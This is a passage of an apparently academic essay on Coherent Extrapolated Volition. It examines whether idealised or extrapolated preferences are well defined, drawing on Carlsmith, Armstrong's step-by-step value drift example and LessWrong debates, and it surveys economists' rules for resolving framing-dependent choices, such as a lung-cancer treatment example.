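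David Sobel (1994) and Connie Rosati (1995) raised a related problem about experience. To compare two lives, an informed self would apparently need to know what living each of them is like. Sobel considered whether she could learn this from reports, but these might not be enough, since some experiences are hard to convey to anyone who hasn't had them. He also considered whether she could live through the lives one after another, but then her memories of the earlier lives would affect how she experienced the later ones. His example is the life of an Amish woman who doesn't know what other options society has for her. Someone who remembered a career in the city would know of at least one such option, so she would not be living that life.

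To avoid this, the informed self could forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end. She would then remember loving quiet in one life and being bored by it in another, and Sobel doubted that she would have a single reliable standpoint for comparing the lives. Rosati added that people can appreciate some lives only if they have a certain temperament. Someone changed enough to appreciate every life might no longer share the outlook of the person she was supposed to advise, and it would be unclear why her preferences should count as that person's good.

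Neither problem affects Lonnie much. He lacks one fact, and almost any way of telling him would lead him to choose water over milk. The critics' cases all concern choices between whole ways of life, or between goods of very different kinds. Full-information theories could therefore be right about ordinary mistakes and still give no single answer about what sort of life is best for someone. CEV needs answers about the best sort of life more often than a doctor does, because it is supposed to determine what kind of future people want.

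An AI with enough computing power could run a model of the person through every order of the arguments, or through a large sample of them, instead of choosing one. Ten arguments can be arranged in 3,628,800 ways. If nearly all the runs agreed, the order would not matter. If they disagreed, the seemingly fair rule of giving each order equal weight would make the result depend on how someone counts the arguments. With one argument on each side, half of the possible orders begin with the argument in favour. If someone splits that argument into two and counts the parts separately, two-thirds of the orders begin with a point in favour, although nobody has said anything new. In the toy case, where the first argument has the most influence, that would be enough to change the most common verdict.

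### Why more facts may not be enough

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith took up these difficulties in a 2021 discussion of the view that what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealised version of that person would value. He was sympathetic to the view, which had been something like his own best guess about ethics.

Carlsmith contrasted people with an imaginary robot whose goal of maximising paperclips is written in one part of its code. An engineer could give the robot more knowledge and intelligence, then check that the goal was unchanged. People's beliefs, values and habits of thought are jumbled together, so a procedure can't keep their values fixed while improving everything else. On the view he was examining, a person's values are whatever the procedure produces. This makes it hard to say when a procedure has damaged someone's values, because there is no independent standard to compare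 the result with.

One of his examples is a novel that contains no false statements or errors of logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that she would become an egoist if she read it. Beforehand she would probably call this brainwashing, and afterwards she would say the book had shown her a better way to live. The condition that she "knew more" doesn't settle whether her idealised self should read the book. If that self must read every book, she will also read some that defend altruism, and the outcome may depend on which she reads first.

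Carlsmith also doubted that full information would resolve a person's conflicts even if the order made no difference. He drew on an idea associated with David Hume, that facts can tell people how to get what they want but not what to want. Someone torn between honesty and kindness may learn exactly what each choice would do to everyone involved, but if she still values both, she must still decide how much each one matters. This is a serious objection to relying on "knew more". Full information would correct Fred's request for box A, but it may not settle Agamemnon's conflict, because he already knows what the sacrifice involves.

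Besides giving people more information, CEV has them think faster and become more like the people they wished they were. Carlsmith argued that specifying these improvements requires further judgements. A designer who favours a calm mood over an angry one, or a vivid imagination over a detached view, must think those states are better for deciding what to value. The designer could instead defer to the person's own views about how to reflect, but the person may be undecided about that too.

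The AI researcher Richard Ngo made a similar point about intelligence, saying there is "no canonical way" to scale a person up. A designer can often strengthen a chess program by letting it search more moves, because the aim of winning stays the same. A human could be made more capable with a larger memory, faster thoughts, weaker fears or stronger empathy, but any of these might change the balance among her motives. For example, a person who could remember every injustice she had suffered might become more vengeful, while one who gained empathy first might not.

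To illustrate how far such improvements could go, Carlsmith imagined a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, which he supposed a mind might need to hold full information. This larger self wants to fill the world with tiny machines that bounce light around in intricate patterns, but it cannot explain why in terms he would understand. The present Carlsmith would like a world of happy puppies, which the larger self regards as a terrible mistake. He could not say whether that self had seen something precious or had gone wrong. In Yudkowsky's terms, this is a volition at a very long distance. Even if the larger self reasons well, that may not reassure anyone, because the present Carlsmith cannot check its reasoning.

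The process of reflection might also have no natural stopping point. Carlsmith considered defining his values as what ten copies of him would want after a thousand years of thought, with another ten copies checking each step for another thousand years. He then asked why not use a hundred copies, a billion years, or more levels of checking. Any limit might leave an error that a longer process would have removed. The lack of a stopping point would do no harm if the answers stopped changing after enough thought. He allowed that they might, and that many different procedures might reach the same answers, but he found nothing in the theory to guarantee it.

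His argument leaves some questions with a determinate answer. He thought that few of his possible idealised selves were likely to devote themselves to eating bricks, and that none of the remotely plausible ones would torture cats. Such conduct would be a mistake for him even if those selves disagreed about much else. A defender of CEV made a similar point in a LessWrong discussion with a critic who doubted that people's preferences were coherent. The defender told the critic to send over all the money in his bank account. The critic declined, but said that keeping the money was his present self's preference and that a good enough argument might change his mind. That is a fair reply, but only an unusual argument would persuade him to give his savings to a stranger for nothing.

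Carlsmith concluded that people cannot simply discover their values, but must partly create them by deciding which of their possible selves to trust. *Dealing with Moral Multiplicity* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2013) similarly holds that anyone who had developed differently would have had different moral views, and that each person can decide whether to move towards the views of others because of this. If Carlsmith is right, an AI that computed an answer for someone would have made a choice that she had not yet made. But he established only that an idealised self need not give a single answer. Whether a real person's idealised selves would disagree, and on how many questions, depends on human psychology.

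### A chain of acceptable steps

Disagreement between possible selves is not the only danger, because reflection could also lead reliably to a bad result. Armstrong (2013), in *Mahatma Armstrong*, described how his own extrapolation might go wrong although each version of him had a reason for the next change:

1. He wants to be more altruistic, so he makes himself value other humans more.
2. The second Armstrong becomes a perfect utilitarian, who counts everyone's welfare equally, and cares more about animals too.
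3. The third sees no good reason to value humans above animals and extends equal concern to all sentient creatures.
4. The fourth finds sentience ill-defined and arbitrary, and extends his concern to all living things.
5. The fifth notices that the boundary of life is also unclear, because of viruses, and decides to value everything worthwhile, including art and beauty.
6. The sixth reflects that anything might be beautiful to the right observer, so he values everything.
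7. The seventh is distressed that animals eat one another and destroy valuable rocks. He decides to destroy all life and preserve the remaining objects in a world of stasis.

Armstrong claimed only that this could happen, not that it would. He gave the final values no credit for having grown out of his own, since he thought torture could also make him accept any values. A supporter of CEV might object that he would reach these values by following the path he wanted to follow. Armstrong answered that, knowing where it led, he would want a different path.

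Yudkowsky replied in the comments with a short scene in which he shows the sequence to a young AI as an example of how CEV should not work. The AI asks him to identify the first forbidden step and state the general rule that prohibits it. A reader, cousin_it, continued the scene. The human admits that he isn't smart enough to answer and asks the AI to make him a little smarter. The AI agrees, and asks for the general rule that determines which upgrades are safe. The human is stuck, because he needs better judgement to decide what would improve his judgement.

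Other readers did propose steps to forbid. One blamed the first, because "more altruism" is too vague to preserve what a person cares about. Another blamed the last, because it was the only one that seemed to him plainly wrong. A third pointed out that the fifth Armstrong reasons in a circle when he decides to value whatever is worthwhile, and expected a more intelligent Armstrong to be better at spotting such mistakes. This last criticism weakens the example considerably, since CEV involves better thinking as well as more altruism. But a chain with better arguments could still end in values that the original person would reject, and the readers disagreed about where this one fails, which suggests that the error would not be easy to find.

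Under one possible rule, the AI may change someone's values only if she would accept everything the change would eventually lead to. Since the first Armstrong rejects the seventh's values, the AI would not make even the first change. The reader who suggested this rule saw that it would also let a committed racist refuse to learn anything that would end his racism. Lukas Gloor, who writes on metaethics, compared Armstrong's reaction to that of an eighteenth-century man who opposes rights for black people because rights for women would be next. Such a man rejects a conclusion before hearing the case for it, and he may not realise that his present values have consequences he would find even more absurd.

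Asking the self at the end of the chain is no safer. Carlsmith observed that if someone brainwashed him into valuing paperclips, they could also make him regard the brainwashing as enlightenment. Another reader suggested simulating an argument between the first Armstrong and the seventh to see whether the first would be convinced. This raised the question of whether hypnosis or clever manipulation would count as convincing him.

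Vladimir Nesov, another contributor to LessWrong, had defended a more trusting approach in an earlier discussion of Marcello's objection. He argued that a mind could keep reflecting on how it reflects and improve its methods. If it regretted a change, it would have found an error, which it could usually correct. If it had no regrets, Nesov saw no reason to call its growth a failure merely because it was incoherent. His proposal would catch many ordinary mistakes, but a person won't regret an error if he has lost the part of himself that would object to it. The seventh Armstrong, for example, regrets only that he didn't reach his conclusion sooner.

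In the comments on Armstrong's post, he and his readers also disagreed about how many end points there should be. An *attractor* is a state in which a process settles from many different starting points. Armstrong suggested that if CEV had only a small set of attractors, its outcome would depend more on the process than on people's initial values. When cousin_it remarked that a small set might instead mean that objective morality exists, Armstrong imagined ten trillion moral starting points leading to a thousand attractors. He said that a thousand end points would rule out a single true morality, and that the process would clearly be flawed. A reader objected that many sound procedures for finding the best solution also lead from countless starting points to a few end points.

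Varying the details of the procedure for one person, and then varying the person under one procedure, would be more informative than counting end points, which does not settle the question. The results reflect something about the people if Fred ends up in much the same place under every sensible procedure and people with different values end up in different places. But if Fred's end point changes whenever the designer reorders the arguments, the designer largely determines the result. One of Armstrong's readers expected to be swayed in something like this way, since a hundred heartwarming stories might make a person care more about others and a hundred stories of cruelty might make the same person care less.

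Yudkowsky accepted part of this in the 2004 essay. CEV is supposed to revise its own rules until people's extrapolated selves would approve of them, and he acknowledged that different starting definitions might lead to different end points. The designer's first choices may therefore still affect the result, even though the procedure can correct itself.

### Drawing a procedure at random

The LessWrong contributor orthonormal accepted that CEV is likely to be chaotic in this way but argued that it would still be worth having. He gave the example of emulating a thousand copies of the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who would live together comfortably and without ageing while they discussed what the AI should do with the universe. The AI would carry out a workable plan once a large supermajority supported it. Slightly different versions of this procedure might lead to very different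 futures, but orthonormal would be happy with the result of any version picked at random. He said that even if CEV has many possible answers, that doesn't make a universe of paperclips as good an answer as any other.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks path dependence makes CEV worthless. A patient may still be glad to have an operation when she doesn't know which of several competent surgeons will perform it. Drawing at random also limits the designer's power somewhat, because he can't pick the procedure that leads to the future he prefers.

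Under this approach, however, there is no longer a single answer to what humanity wants, because the draw selects one of several acceptable answers. The designer still decides which procedures belong to the class. A thousand copies of Christiano will probably not reach the same plans as a thousand copies of a Buddhist nun, or as a group chosen by lot from the world's population. Even if the designer included all three, he would still have to decide how likely each one is to be drawn.

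The reply also depends on nearly every procedure in the class leading to a good outcome. If one in a hundred ended as Armstrong's chain does, a random draw would carry a 1% risk of destroying all life. The supermajority rule offers some protection, since a few copies who went astray could not impose their plan. It offers less protection against a tendency that all thousand copies share, and copies of one person share many tendencies. Carlsmith suggested that an idea might be so infectious that it would take over every version of him on the way to full information. Drawing again from the same class would not help against that, but more varied participants might, if they did not all find the same idea irresistible.

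Defenders can reduce both the spread and the danger by extrapolating less. A suggestion on LessWrong is that people's values may develop in a fairly stable direction at first, even if they have no well-defined limit. A person twice as intelligent, with ten times the information and ten times as long to think, might give much the same answers under many procedures, while a mind like Carlsmith's galaxy-sized self might not. The AI would then stop at the moderate stage. The designer would also have to decide exactly where to stop, though the choice would matter little if the answers stayed roughly constant over a wide range. However, moderate extrapolation might leave in place errors that only a much better mind would notice.

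Whether a random draw is acceptable also depends on how strongly a person already feels about the questions on which the procedures disagree. Some people argue that betting on open-ended reflection is safe because they gain if all procedures reach the same answer and lose nothing if the procedures disagree. In a response to Carlsmith, Gloor rejected this reasoning for anyone with firm convictions. A person with no settled view about animals may be content to let the draw decide how animals are treated in the future. Someone who has thought about the question for years and believes that farming animals is gravely wrong would lose something she cares about if the drawn procedure allowed it. She might still prefer the draw to a world of paperclips, but she would have good reason to object to the designer's choice of a class of procedures if another equally sensible class would have protected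 the animals.

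## Rules for choosing among one person's conflicting answers

A patient with lung cancer can have surgery (A), radiation (B) or no treatment (C). In frame 1, her doctor describes the outcomes by how many patients survive, and she ranks A over B over C. In frame 2, the doctor describes the same outcomes by how many patients die, and she ranks B over A over C. She understands that the figures are equivalent, but her ranking still depends on which description she is given.

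An AI choosing her treatment needs a rule for turning her two rankings into one decision. If premise 4 of the objection is right, every such rule requires a value judgement that her answers do not supply. Economists face the same difficulty when they ask what is good for consumers whose choices depend on framing, and several of their rules would apply to her.

### What would make a frame neutral

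The AI could go by her ranking in a neutral frame and ignore the others. The designer would first have to decide which features of the situation belong to the frame. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, suggest deciding this by imagining that someone else chooses for her. A red car is red whoever chooses it, so its colour belongs to the car. The time at which she chooses changes when someone else chooses for her, so it belongs to the frame.

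This test suits CEV, where an AI chooses on people's behalf, and it counts the doctor's wording as part of the frame. Its implications are less clear for the Republican who rejects a carbon tax and accepts an offset, since the ticket may carry the same label whoever buys it. Bernheim and Rangel accept that analysts will disagree about what counts as part of the frame.

A neutral description of the treatments is harder to define. If "neutral" means that the description does not influence her, the designer can recognise it only by comparing her answer with the one she would give free of influence, which is the answer he is trying to find. Replacing the sentences with a table of figures would not solve the problem, because the columns need headings, and "alive after five years" draws attention to different people than "dead within five years" does.

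Sometimes there is independent evidence for trusting one frame. Bernheim and Rangel imagine someone who chooses one option when he hears both described aloud, and the other when part of the description is in writing. If the room was too dark to read, the choice he made when he heard both described is the better guide, and we can tell this without judging the options themselves. Similarly, the doctor could rely on the patient's answer to the survival figures if she had misread the mortality figures, but she understood both.

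In *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, Goldin and Reck (2018) explain that economists can sometimes observe a frame in which everyone is known to pick what they most prefer. A price tag that includes sales tax is a plausible example, because shoppers don't have to remember to add the tax. Goldin and Reck see little reason to expect such a frame when choices depend on the default or on the order of the options. Some option has to come first on a list, and the doctor has to mention one of the figures first.

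### Showing her both descriptions

The doctor could instead give the patient both descriptions and go by the ranking she then reports. In *Framing, Fast and Slow*, Lawson, Larrick and colleagues tested this approach on 1,846 people in two sessions at least a day apart. They used six kinds of framing problem, with two versions of each. In one problem, participants judged the health of a man who loves desserts, described as getting either 20% of his calories from desserts or 80% from other foods. Everyone answered every problem in both frames, but some people saw one frame in each session and others saw the two side by side.

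People were more consistent when they saw the frames side by side. Lawson and colleagues also made some participants answer quickly and others slowly. Hurrying people who saw the frames side by side made them less consistent, but slowing people down did not make them more consistent than letting them take their own time.

In a separate study, Lawson and colleagues put both frames of a problem about gains and losses on the same page and varied which came first. When the gain frame came first, more people chose the certain option in both frames. Lawson and colleagues infer that people anchored on the first frame they read and made their second answer match their first. They tested this only for gains and losses, so people may behave differently with the other kinds of problem.

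If the patient reacts this way, she will choose surgery when the doctor starts with the survivors and radiation when the doctor starts with the deaths. She will be consistent either way, but the doctor's choice of order will determine her treatment. An AI with a good model of her could simulate her response to both orders and compare the results. If she reached the same ranking each time, as people largely did in Druckman's experiments with opposing wordings, the rule would have worked. If she didn't, the designer would again have two rankings and have to choose an order instead of a description.

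### Keeping what survives every frame

Bernheim and Rangel propose a more cautious rule. They call x "unambiguously chosen" over y, written x P* y, if the person never chooses y when x is available. This must hold for every set of options that contains both x and y, in every frame the analyst has decided to consider.

The rule ranks C below both A and B, because the patient never chooses C when A or B is available (A P* C and B P* C). It leaves A and B unranked, because she chooses A over B in frame 1 and B over A in frame 2.

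The relation P* can never form a cycle, because the person always chooses something from the options available. If x ranked above y, y above z and z above x, she could choose none of the three when all were available, since each would have another ranked above it.

Yudkowsky's pizza diner is a good test case. The diner prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. Suppose the diner chooses onions when offered all three. Then onions rank above pineapple, and pineapple ranks above mushrooms. Onions and mushrooms are unranked, because the diner chooses mushrooms when those are the only two options but onions when pineapple is also available. Onions are therefore the only topping with nothing ranked above them. One of Yudkowsky's suggestions for the diner also leads to onions.

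Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f)*, independently developed a similar model of choice with frames. Their model ranks x above y if the person chooses x in every frame when only those two are available. This gives the same result for the patient. For the diner, however, comparing only pairs makes the ranking circular again, and Salant and Rubinstein need a further condition on people's choices to exclude such cases.

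Bernheim and Rangel also prove that P* ranks as many options as any relation can without overruling a choice that the analyst has agreed to respect. This bears directly on premise 4, because ranking surgery above radiation overrules her choice in frame 2, and the reverse ranking overrules her choice in frame 1. The two choices alone give no reason to overrule one rather than the other.

The designer also has to judge which frames to count. Suppose a third frame, in which the doctor dwells on scars and nausea and barely mentions the cancer, leads the patient to choose no treatment. If the designer includes this frame, surgery and radiation no longer rank above C, and the rule gives no guidance. In one of Salant and Rubinstein's examples, a consumer multiplies the value of each product by the number of advertisements for it, so enough advertising could lead him to choose any product. An AI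 that could try every possible description would probably find one that led the patient to choose almost any option.

Bernheim and Rangel warn that inconsistencies across all conceivable situations might make choice "essentially useless as a normative guide", and they would exclude situations that confuse or manipulate the person. Most people would probably agree that the third frame is manipulative, but they might disagree about a doctor who describes every death in detail because he thinks patients underestimate the danger of surgery.

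The rule can also miss preferences a person has. Salant and Rubinstein describe someone who goes down a list and takes the first item that is good enough. If the list can come in any order, he will choose each acceptable item under some order. The rule then leaves all of them unranked, although in the model he values some more than others. More generally, Salant and Rubinstein warn that equating what people choose with what is good for them requires a strong assumption.

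The rule still shows that leaving the patient untreated would be a mistake, since she ranks that option last in both frames. The suggestion that CEV should abstain whenever a wish depends on the frame would leave her untreated, because the AI can't rank surgery against radiation. Even a coin toss between the two treatments would be better, and so would asking her to decide.

### Averaging the frames

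Averaging avoids the gap between A and B. Suppose the AI can measure how strongly the patient favours each treatment in each frame. For each treatment, it averages the two measurements, giving frame 1 a weight *w* between 0 and 1 and frame 2 a weight of 1 − *w*.

| Treatment | Value in frame 1 | Value in frame 2 | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery (A) | 10 | 4 | 4 + 6*w* |
| Radiation (B) | 7 | 9 | 9 − 2*w* |
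| No treatment (C) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Surgery scores higher than radiation when 4 + 6*w* is greater than 9 − 2*w*, that is, when *w* is above 0.625. With equal weights, radiation wins by 8 to 7. With a weight of 0.7 on frame 1, surgery wins by 8.2 to 7.6. Having no treatment comes last at any weight, which her answers already settle, so the weight only decides between surgery and radiation, which her answers leave open.

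A designer who gives the frames equal weights still has to judge how the numbers compare between frames. If he halves all the values in frame 2, they still describe the same preferences within that frame, since radiation stays ahead of surgery and the gaps between radiation, surgery and no treatment keep the same proportions. Yet with equal weights, surgery now wins by 6 to 5.75. To know which scale is right, he would have to know whether her feelings about the treatments are stronger in one frame than in the other. A brain measurement might help, but he would have to decide that the strength of that signal is what counts.

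Giving frames equal weight also requires a way to count them. A doctor could describe deaths during surgery on one page and deaths within five years on another. If each page counts as a frame, the survival description gets only a third of the weight. Bernheim and Rangel point out that counting frames can't determine which answer to choose, because anyone can add small variations of a frame.

They also consider weighting frames by how often people encounter them. Their example is someone who plans patiently for the future but gives in to temptation when the moment comes. Counting all the dates from which he could consider a choice favours his patient side, since most come well before the temptation, but counting the choices he faces in daily life may favour his impatient side. A common frame is also not necessarily a good one, because people may understand their options only when someone presents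 them in an unusual way. A designer who gave the rare frame more weight for this reason would be relying on his own view of what good decisions require.

### Treating some answers as mistakes

If one of the patient's rankings is a mistake, the AI can discard it and doesn't need weights. Bernheim and Rangel define a mistake as a choice that someone makes while misunderstanding the available options or their consequences, and that conflicts with choices the same person makes with a better understanding. For example, American visitors to Britain often look left before stepping into the road, although the traffic comes from the right. Bernheim and Rangel would treat this as a mistake rather than as evidence that the visitors want to be run over.

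Many behavioural economists treat inconsistent choices in general as mistakes and try to reconstruct what people would have chosen if they had reasoned correctly, a method known as "preference purification". Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, for example, describe bad decisions as those people would not have made if they had paid full attention and had complete information, unlimited ability to think and complete self-control. This standard is close to CEV's, which is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were.

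Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* that the method relies on a strange picture of human beings, in which a rational agent with consistent preferences is trapped inside a psychological shell that causes the inconsistencies. Economists who use the method describe the psychology of the shell in detail, but they take the inner agent's rationality for granted and do not explain how it would form its preferences. If fear shapes the patient's ranking in one frame and hope shapes it in the other, removing both might leave no ranking of surgery and radiation.

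The main example is an experiment in which students valued a coffee mug. Some chose between the mug and various sums of money, and their median valuation was $3.12. Others were given the mug first and then said whether they would sell it for each of the same sums. Their median valuation was $7.12. It is hard to think of a good reason for so large a difference, but this does not help anyone decide whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

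Infante and colleagues accept that some mistakes are uncontroversial. Energy companies sell the same electricity under complicated tariffs, and customers often fail to choose the cheapest. Customers agree that they want to pay less, so comparing bills gives an objective ranking of the tariffs. No such ranking exists for a mug and a sum of money. The patient's case lies in between. If she wanted only to live as long as possible, survival statistics would be enough to rank the treatments. If she also cares about the risk of dying during surgery, someone has to decide how to weigh an early death against a longer life, which the statistics don't determine.

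In *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, Beck (2023) defends preference purification by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. He argues that an account based on structural rationality does not need an inner rational agent. On this view, the patient's rankings are defective because they conflict, regardless of the mental process behind them.

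This may answer the psychological criticism, but it doesn't tell the AI which ranking to correct. A over B over C is perfectly consistent if she holds to it in both frames, and so is B over A over C. Infante and colleagues give a similar example involving gambles:

- In one choice, people can have $500,000 for certain, or a gamble with a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing.
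- In the other, they can have an 11% chance of $500,000 or a 10% chance of $2,500,000, and otherwise they get nothing.

Many people take the certain sum in the first choice and the chance of $2,500,000 in the second. Expected utility theory requires them to choose the option with the larger prize both times or neither time, but it does not determine which.

### What other people's choices reveal

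Goldin and Reck look for evidence in the choices of people whom the frame does not affect. In their example, an internet company asks its customers for permission to use their data. When customers have to opt in, 40% give permission. When they have to opt out, 65% do. No customer faces both policies, so the company can't see directly who would switch. Goldin and Reck's basic method relies on four assumptions:

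- The policy can affect what customers choose, but not which outcome they prefer.
- Which policy a customer faces has nothing to do with what she would choose under either.
- A customer who would choose the same thing under both policies prefers what she chooses.
- If the policy influences customers at all, it moves them all in the same direction.

Under these assumptions, the 40% who opted in would have given permission under either policy, and the 35% who opted out would have refused under either. So 75% of customers choose consistently, and about 53% of those (40 out of 75) prefer to give permission. The other 25% of customers follow the default. Without the last assumption, Goldin and Reck can conclude only that at least 53% of the consistent customers prefer to give permission.

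The same arithmetic works for McNeil and colleagues' lung cancer study, if its two groups were comparable. In one group 18% favoured radiation, and in the other 44% did. On Goldin and Reck's assumptions, 18% would favour radiation in both frames, 56% would favour surgery in both, and 26% would switch. About three-quarters of those who do not switch therefore prefer surgery.

But the patient is one of the switchers. Goldin and Reck suggest ways to estimate what the switchers as a group prefer. A researcher can assume that their preferences resemble those of consistent people with the same observable characteristics, such as education. Or she can find a factor, such as time pressure, that affects how easily the frame sways people but not what they want, and study those who stop switching when the pressure eases.

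Switchers can want different things from other people. In data on workplace pensions, Goldin and Reck found that employees who were more sensitive to the default were also more likely to prefer enrolment. It would therefore be risky to assume that the patient resembles people who never switch. Even a good estimate would only describe switchers as a group. If 80% of them preferred surgery, a doctor could reasonably guess that the patient does too, but that assumes she has a preference. Goldin and Reck note that anyone who thinks inconsistent people have no relevant preference should not go beyond the result for consistent people.

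Consistent answers can also be mistaken. Someone may always take a small reward today over a larger one later, whichever is the default, yet wish he were more patient. Goldin and Reck acknowledge that their method would treat his impatience as his preference.

### Why behaviour alone cannot identify mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an AI could not tell which of the patient's choices were mistakes just from knowing everything she would ever do. They describe a person by a *reward function*, R, which gives the value she places on each action in each situation, and a *planner*, p, which turns those values into behaviour and includes all her skills and biases. Together these produce her *policy*, π, which specifies what she does in every situation, so p(R) = π.

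Suppose the AI knows π perfectly and has to work out R. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any reward function whatever, there is a planner that would produce exactly the behaviour the AI has observed. The proof takes one line, since a planner can simply produce π whatever the person values. All of these accounts would fit the patient's choices:

- She prefers surgery, and the mortality figures frighten her into a mistake.
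- She prefers radiation, and the survival figures give her false confidence.
- She has no preference between the treatments and wants only to go along with the doctor's emphasis.
- She wants to die as soon as possible and is extremely bad at getting what she wants.

More observations of her behaviour would not help, because each account already predicts all of it.

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by taking the simplest, a rule called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an account of a person by the length of the shortest computer program that describes her planner and reward function. Some absurd accounts are among the simplest. One is that she is perfectly rational and values doing exactly what she does. Another is that she values nothing and behaves as she does anyway. Both require little more than a description of her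 behaviour, while a realistic account must also list her biases.

Any realistic account also has an opposite that is about as simple, in which all her preferences are reversed and her planner pursues the opposite of what she wants. An AI that chose the wrong account could do her great harm. These results about simplicity are not fully rigorous, because a program's length depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann have to assume a reasonable one.

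They conclude that the AI needs "normative assumptions" about what people value or how they go wrong, and that it cannot derive these from observation. This is very close to premise 4. A defender of CEV can reply that the AI would inspect the patient's brain as well as her behaviour. That could rule out some planners, since her brain probably contains nothing resembling a mechanism for defeating her own aims. But as with Muehlhauser and Helm's hidden utility function, someone would still have to decide which processes in the brain represent her values and which are biases.

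Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about when others are being irrational, so they must already share many of these assumptions. Almost everyone would reject the idea that the patient wants to die and keeps failing. Value judgements that nearly everyone makes give a designer little power over the outcome. But people would probably disagree about whether her fear of dying on the operating table is a bias or a good reason to choose radiation, and her treatment depends on the answer.

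### Extrapolating her as she wishes

CEV's designer need not build in any of these rules. CEV extrapolates people's wishes "as we wish that extrapolated", so the AI could work out which rule the patient would want it to use, leaving the value judgement to her rather than the designer. She might want it to discount her fear of surgery, take the fear seriously, or give each frame a certain weight.

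The question of how to extrapolate her volition can also be framed in different ways. The AI could consider whether she would like it to correct her mistakes or to overrule some of her choices. Both phrases could describe the same procedure, but the first sounds much more attractive. Benjamin and colleagues had a small version of this problem with the word "but" on the Cornell students' screens.

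Suppose the patient would tell the AI to trust her frame 1 ranking if asked in frame 1, and her frame 2 ranking if asked in frame 2. The AI then has two conflicting answers about which ranking to use. It could consider which of these answers she would want it to follow, but that question also has to be framed. If her answers keep splitting in the same way, the regress will not end, however many further questions the AI considers.

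Bernheim and Rangel raise the same problem for meta-choices, or choices between choices. They argue that a meta-choice is just another choice, and that ranking it above the original ones already favours one kind of choice over another. An economist could try to justify this ranking by letting people choose whether their meta-choices should count, but the process has "no logical stopping point". The answers could be circular, or each level could contradict the one below it.

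They also show that a meta-choice may not be impartial. A person may prefer one option when she chooses in advance and another when the moment comes. She has to decide which choice to trust before that moment, so she decides while she still prefers the first option. A similar problem could arise in an experiment that Infante and colleagues describe, where employees picked a snack for delivery a week later. They were more likely to pick an unhealthy one if they chose late in the afternoon, when most of them were presumably hungrier. If someone asked them which choice to honour, they would again be either hungry or full.

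A defender might look for a rule that the patient would still choose after the AI had used it to extrapolate her. Such a rule could end the regress, but there may be more than one. In the case above, the rules "trust frame 1" and "trust frame 2" both pass this test, because each leads to a patient who endorses the corresponding frame. Which rule the AI finds depends on the starting point. This is a simple case of the dependence on starting definitions that Yudkowsky conceded in 2004.

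Grüne-Yanoff concludes from framing that a fully specified procedure cannot always deliver an unambiguous decision, even with enough information. He thinks people also have to compare different ways of framing a problem and argue about them. CEV could model these arguments, but the designer would then need to decide how they end.

### Replies to the regress

One reply is that higher-level wishes may be steadier than the choices they govern. A smoker's desire for a cigarette comes and goes, but she may wish every day that she did not want to smoke. Yudkowsky's Fred hates Steve but firmly believes that hatred never justifies killing. If the patient has a settled view that fear should not determine important decisions, she may give the same answer however the AI words its question about her fear, in which case the regress would end at its first step.

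Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment gives this reply some support, since people changed their choices more often than they dropped the rules they had selected. But they had not heard arguments against those rules, and Slovic and Tversky's results suggest that support for a general rule can also depend on the frame.

Higher levels also become unfamiliar quickly. Many people have a view about whether they ought to smoke, but far fewer have thought about whether an AI should average their answers across frames, and hardly anyone has an opinion about how to choose between methods of averaging. Since opinions are usually least stable on matters people have barely considered, answers about methods of extrapolation may depend on wording even more than the patient's answers about surgery do. The reply is strongest when a higher-level question concerns a conviction the person already lives by.

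Another reply is that the choice belongs to the person. Someone might value the heat of her food without knowing that spiciness and temperature are different things. Once she learns this, she could come to value either of them, both or neither. She might want the AI to extrapolate her in several ways and give each a percentage weight, and the designer should not make that decision for her. Similarly, the patient could choose to give surgery a weight of 70% and radiation 30%.

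This is a good answer to the claim that the designer must choose the weights himself. It works best when a real person makes the decision. A patient who hears both descriptions and then signs a consent form has ended the regress by acting. Her decision has authority because she made it, and most people would accept it even if a different conversation might have led to another one. If Carlsmith is right that people partly create their values by such decisions, the decision also makes her preference more definite.

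A simulated decision does not clearly have the same authority as a real one. The AI would have to predict what the patient would decide in an imagined conversation, and if her decision depends on the conversation, someone has to choose which one to imagine. CEV could avoid this problem by keeping both treatments available and letting the real patient choose, which fits Yudkowsky's preference for leaving options open. Her doctor's description of the treatments could still influence her choice, but this is already true for patients today. This approach would not work for decisions that the AI has to make before people can consider them, or for people who do not yet exist.

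### Evidence that the regress stops

Researchers could test the defenders' claim about higher-level wishes. They would randomly assign patients to read either the survival or the mortality description and record which treatment each one preferred. Each patient would then read the other description and choose again. Next, researchers would ask patients which answer a doctor should follow if the two conflicted, randomly assigning them to one of two wordings of that question. In a third round, researchers would ask how to settle any remaining disagreement.

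If the regress stops, the difference between the groups should shrink from round to round. In the lung cancer study, the description shifted the share who favoured radiation by 26 percentage points. A shift of 5 points in the second round and almost none in the third would suggest that most people have a stable view about which of their answers to trust. If the shift stayed near 26 points, or grew as the questions became stranger, it would suggest that asking higher-level questions does not settle which answer to trust.

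Researchers would also need to check that patients' second-round answers did not depend on which description they had read first. Otherwise the patients might only be defending their first answer, as people seem to have done when Lawson and colleagues showed them both frames on the same page. Each patient should also see only one wording of each higher-level question, so that agreement between the groups could not come from a wish to be consistent.

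Researchers would then have to repeat the questions some weeks later, because groups given different wordings can agree even if nobody has a view. They would agree, for example, if every patient answered the second-round question by tossing a coin. If the same people later give the same answers under a different wording, chance is no longer a plausible explanation, and the AI could follow those answers without the designer having to choose for them.

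## Combining the frame-dependent wishes of many people

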